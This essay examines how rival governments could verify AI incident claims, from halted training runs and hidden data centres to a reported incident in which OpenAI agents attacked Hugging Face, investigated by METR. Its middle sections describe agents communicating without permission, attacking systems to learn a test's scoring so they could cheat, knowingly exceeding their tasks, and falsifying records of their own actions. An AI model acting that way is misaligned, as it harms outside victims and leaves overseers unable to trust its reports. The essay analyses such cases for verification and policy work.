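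Suppose a government reports that it has halted a dangerous training run at a named data centre with computing power equal to 100,000 H100s, and asks its rival to halt a similar run.

Within an hour, the rival could authenticate the notice and find the site in its own satellite images, which would establish who made the claim and that the site existed, but not much more. It could also ask for the run's start time, the number of chips used and the fingerprint of the last saved model. The answers wouldn't prove anything yet, but they would commit the sender to details that inspectors could check later. If an infrared satellite passed over, it might show less heat from the cooling equipment, but it is uncertain how quickly or clearly a halt would show.

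Satellites could pass over many times within a week, and a lasting drop in heat would support the claim. The absence of a drop wouldn't disprove it, because the company might have given the chips other work, such as answering customers' questions with an older model. The best evidence would come from inspectors on site. The company could switch off the chips in front of them, and they could install cameras to check that nobody switched the chips back on. The inspectors wouldn't need to understand the model or see its code.

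Within a year, and with full cooperation, inspectors could compare the chips with sales records, interview staff and rerun samples of the recorded training. They might then confirm the government's claims about how large the run was and when it stopped. This assumes that researchers solve the remaining technical problems and that the two governments agree on rules for inspection, either of which could easily take longer than a year.

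A hidden second site would defeat all of these checks. A model with a trillion weights and the data needed to resume its training might take up about 16 terabytes. A fast commercial connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy that in less than four hours, probably before any inspectors had set out. The named site could then stay idle for a year while the training continued elsewhere.

Inspecting the named site can't rule out a second one. If the rival put the chance of a second site at 20 per cent beforehand, its estimate should be the same after a perfect inspection, because a government with a second site would be willing to switch off the first. American officials had a similar problem in November 1962, when they could count the missiles leaving Cuba by ship but couldn't confirm that none remained.

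Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government actively hid a site with computing power equal to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, nobody could be sure of finding it, though a site near the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide. How much this uncertainty matters depends on what the government is hiding. The proposals they compare would forbid training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At 40 per cent of maximum speed, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would pass the lowest limit in about three days but would need about eight years to reach the highest. Better methods are reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, so smaller hidden sites will matter more over time.

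Sites too small for large training runs can still be useful for research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that inspectors who check known chips can't detect new methods that researchers develop and use in secret data centres.

Still, halting the named site would make cheating much slower. If the run had 30 days left on 100,000 chips, a hidden site with 10,000 of the same chips would need about 300 days to finish it. The delay would give whistleblowers and intelligence agencies more time to find the site, and it would reduce what the sender gains by lying. The rival would have good reason to slow its own run for a few weeks in return, but not to give it up permanently.

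### Finding out why an AI system attacked

Satellites and meters cannot verify a government's claim that an attack was an accident. The best example of how investigators might check such a claim is the inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI asked METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate how the agents had behaved and why.

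METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was the work of three people, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another American group. They agreed on terms with OpenAI on 29 July and worked at its offices for six days over three visits. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models, worth about $400,000. The report came out on 26 August, about five weeks after OpenAI found that its agents were responsible.

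OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and records of the actions and written reasoning of about 1,300 agents. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had blocked all access to it, even for its own staff, and they could not search the company's systems themselves. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack.

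The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat, and went ahead even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. This is fairly strong evidence that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. To test whether OpenAI had left out important records, METR picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that the records it had covered well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.

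Activity records may not settle such questions, because some agents have tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the records that METR examined contained at least one successful falsification. The falsifications that the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. A government could therefore hand over its records in good faith without knowing that an AI system had altered them.

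### Would a rival government accept such a report?

Beijing would have good reasons to be sceptical of a report like METR's. The investigators were American, OpenAI provided the evidence, and OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions to investigate, which did not include whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it, but a rival government would have to trust METR on that.

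OpenAI also hired outside advisers, including the American security company CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. China would hardly regard CrowdStrike as neutral. The report also left out the exact instructions that OpenAI's researchers had given the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). One of METR's seven questions was about the instructions, but a suspicious government would want to read the originals, because it would expect to find an order to attack in them.

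Even the original instructions might not show whether an escape was intended. An intelligence agency could deliberately weaken the safeguards around a test and let the AI agents escape on their own. The agents' reasoning would then look much like the reasoning METR read, because they wouldn't know that anyone had wanted them to escape. Like Dobrynin, they would be unwitting participants, so questioning them could not reveal what their superiors intended.

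The victim's records would be more persuasive. Hugging Face published its own technical account on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's, and it agrees with METR about when the attack on its systems ended. If American agents broke into a Chinese company, Beijing would have that company's records. It could withhold some details and ask Washington for a full account. It would be difficult to invent an account that matched the withheld details. But a match would only confirm what the agents had done, because a government that had ordered the attack would also have accurate records and could leave out the order.

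Beijing would probably accept such a report as evidence of what happened but not of why. Investigators from a third country, or a team chosen by both governments, would make it more convincing, especially if they could choose which records to see. Companies could also prepare before anything goes wrong. According to The Decoder, METR wants them to record incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's findings. A report on one incident is easier to believe if the same investigators have already published embarrassing findings about other incidents.

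### Notices that the other side could check

The United States and the Soviet Union backed up official notices with independent monitoring. In September 1987 they agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in the State Department in Washington and the defence ministry in Moscow, connected by a secure line. The line opened in spring 1988, and by the end of that year the centres had exchanged 1,800 treaty messages. Almost all of them concerned the new treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, according to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012).

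The American senators who first proposed the centres also wanted them to manage crises and discuss nuclear doctrine, but the centres mainly sent notices that other agreements required, in fixed formats. In *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) argue that this narrow role made it easier to extend the system to new treaties. Officials had approved the kinds of notice in advance, so staff didn't need a minister's permission for each one. Staff also tested the line with a human operator every two hours, so a fault would not stay hidden until a crisis.

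The notices were believable because both countries could check many of them. Under the New START treaty of 2010, each side told the other how many missiles, launchers and bombers it had and where they were, and reported changes. The treaty also provided for satellite monitoring and inspections to confirm the information, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. Analysts could use the other side's notices to identify what they were looking at, and the chance of an inspection made a false notice risky. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that the exchanges and inspections gave the United States information it could not have got any other way.

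An AI channel has no equivalent yet, and a model is much easier to move unseen than a missile. Software also seems harder to fit into a system of notices. The American centre exchanged 12,892 New START notices between 2017 and 2022 but only 26 about cybersecurity, according to the centres' own statistics, published by Gottemoeller and Zhukov. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the treaty required a steady flow of notices about routine movements, but it suggests that an AI channel would get little use without a list of routine events to report.

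The centres have also been used for more than treaty business. After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States raised the alert level of its forces and told Moscow through the centres that the alert was "not directed at Russia". Russia couldn't verify American intentions, but it could see the reason for the alert on television, which would rarely be possible in an AI incident.

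In January 1995 Norway told Russia's foreign ministry in advance that it would launch a research rocket. The notice was genuine and true, but it never reached the Russian officers watching for missiles, and President Boris Yeltsin and his military leaders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the system for ordering a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think that a message through the Russian centre would probably have reached the right people. An AI notice sent to the wrong ministry might also never reach the people who need it.

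The system of checked notices ended during the war in Ukraine. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and stopped providing the required data and notices. The United States stopped providing its own data in March and its notices in June, according to the State Department (2025). The treaty expired in February 2026, and six months later the two governments were not discussing a replacement, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). The line itself stayed in use after the cooperation stopped. In 2023 the two sides were still testing it daily and had committed to using it for notices of missile launches.

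China might find the routine harder to adopt than the technology. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that the Chinese government is not used to regular messages that senior officials don't constantly supervise. If every AI notice needed those officials' approval, a duty officer could not send one in time to be useful.

### When demanding proof delays a warning

Inspecting a training run can expose secrets, because an inspector might need to see the code, the data or the model itself, which are what a rival's intelligence services would most like to steal. OpenAI invited American investigators from METR but let them quote only 30 passages of the agents' original reasoning, and it removed some figures to protect commercial secrets. It would presumably show a Chinese inspector much less.

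Baker and colleagues suggest using devices that check a claim without revealing the data behind it, and inspecting only very large projects. These precautions would help with treaties about training, but they suit emergencies less well, because an incident may involve a single model on a few machines, and the recipient may urgently need to know how that model works.

Demanding proof can also delay honest warnings. According to Forlini, Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July, and the company found evidence against its own agents on 20 July. If Washington had notified Beijing on 17 July, it might honestly have described OpenAI as a possible victim, and would have had to correct that a few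 days later.

If a government treats every correction as an exposed lie, the other side will learn to say nothing until it is sure. In this case, that would have meant waiting until 20 July for OpenAI to identify its agents, and until late August for METR's account of their motives. An agent attacking foreign networks could do a lot of harm in either period. Scrutiny can discourage companies as well as governments. METR admits that worry about making AI companies less willing to invite outside investigators influenced its judgement in drafting the report, though it stands by its conclusions.

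The best compromise is probably to let a government send a warning at once, with each statement marked as confirmed, suspected or unknown, and provide the evidence later. To keep this from becoming an excuse for lying, the two sides could agree on dates for updates, perhaps after a day, a week and a month, and keep every version. An honest sender's account should become more detailed as its engineers learn more, while a dishonest sender would have to keep its story consistent with the evidence the recipient was collecting.

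How much proof countries demand should depend on what the sender asks them to do. If the sender asks them to block certain traffic or repair a flaw in their software, they usually lose little by complying, and their own engineers can check whether the flaw exists. A valid signature and a call-back would be enough. If the sender asks them to leave a compromised machine running, call off their investigators or halt one of their own training runs, they would be taking a serious risk on the sender's word, and they should first ask for evidence outside the sender's control.
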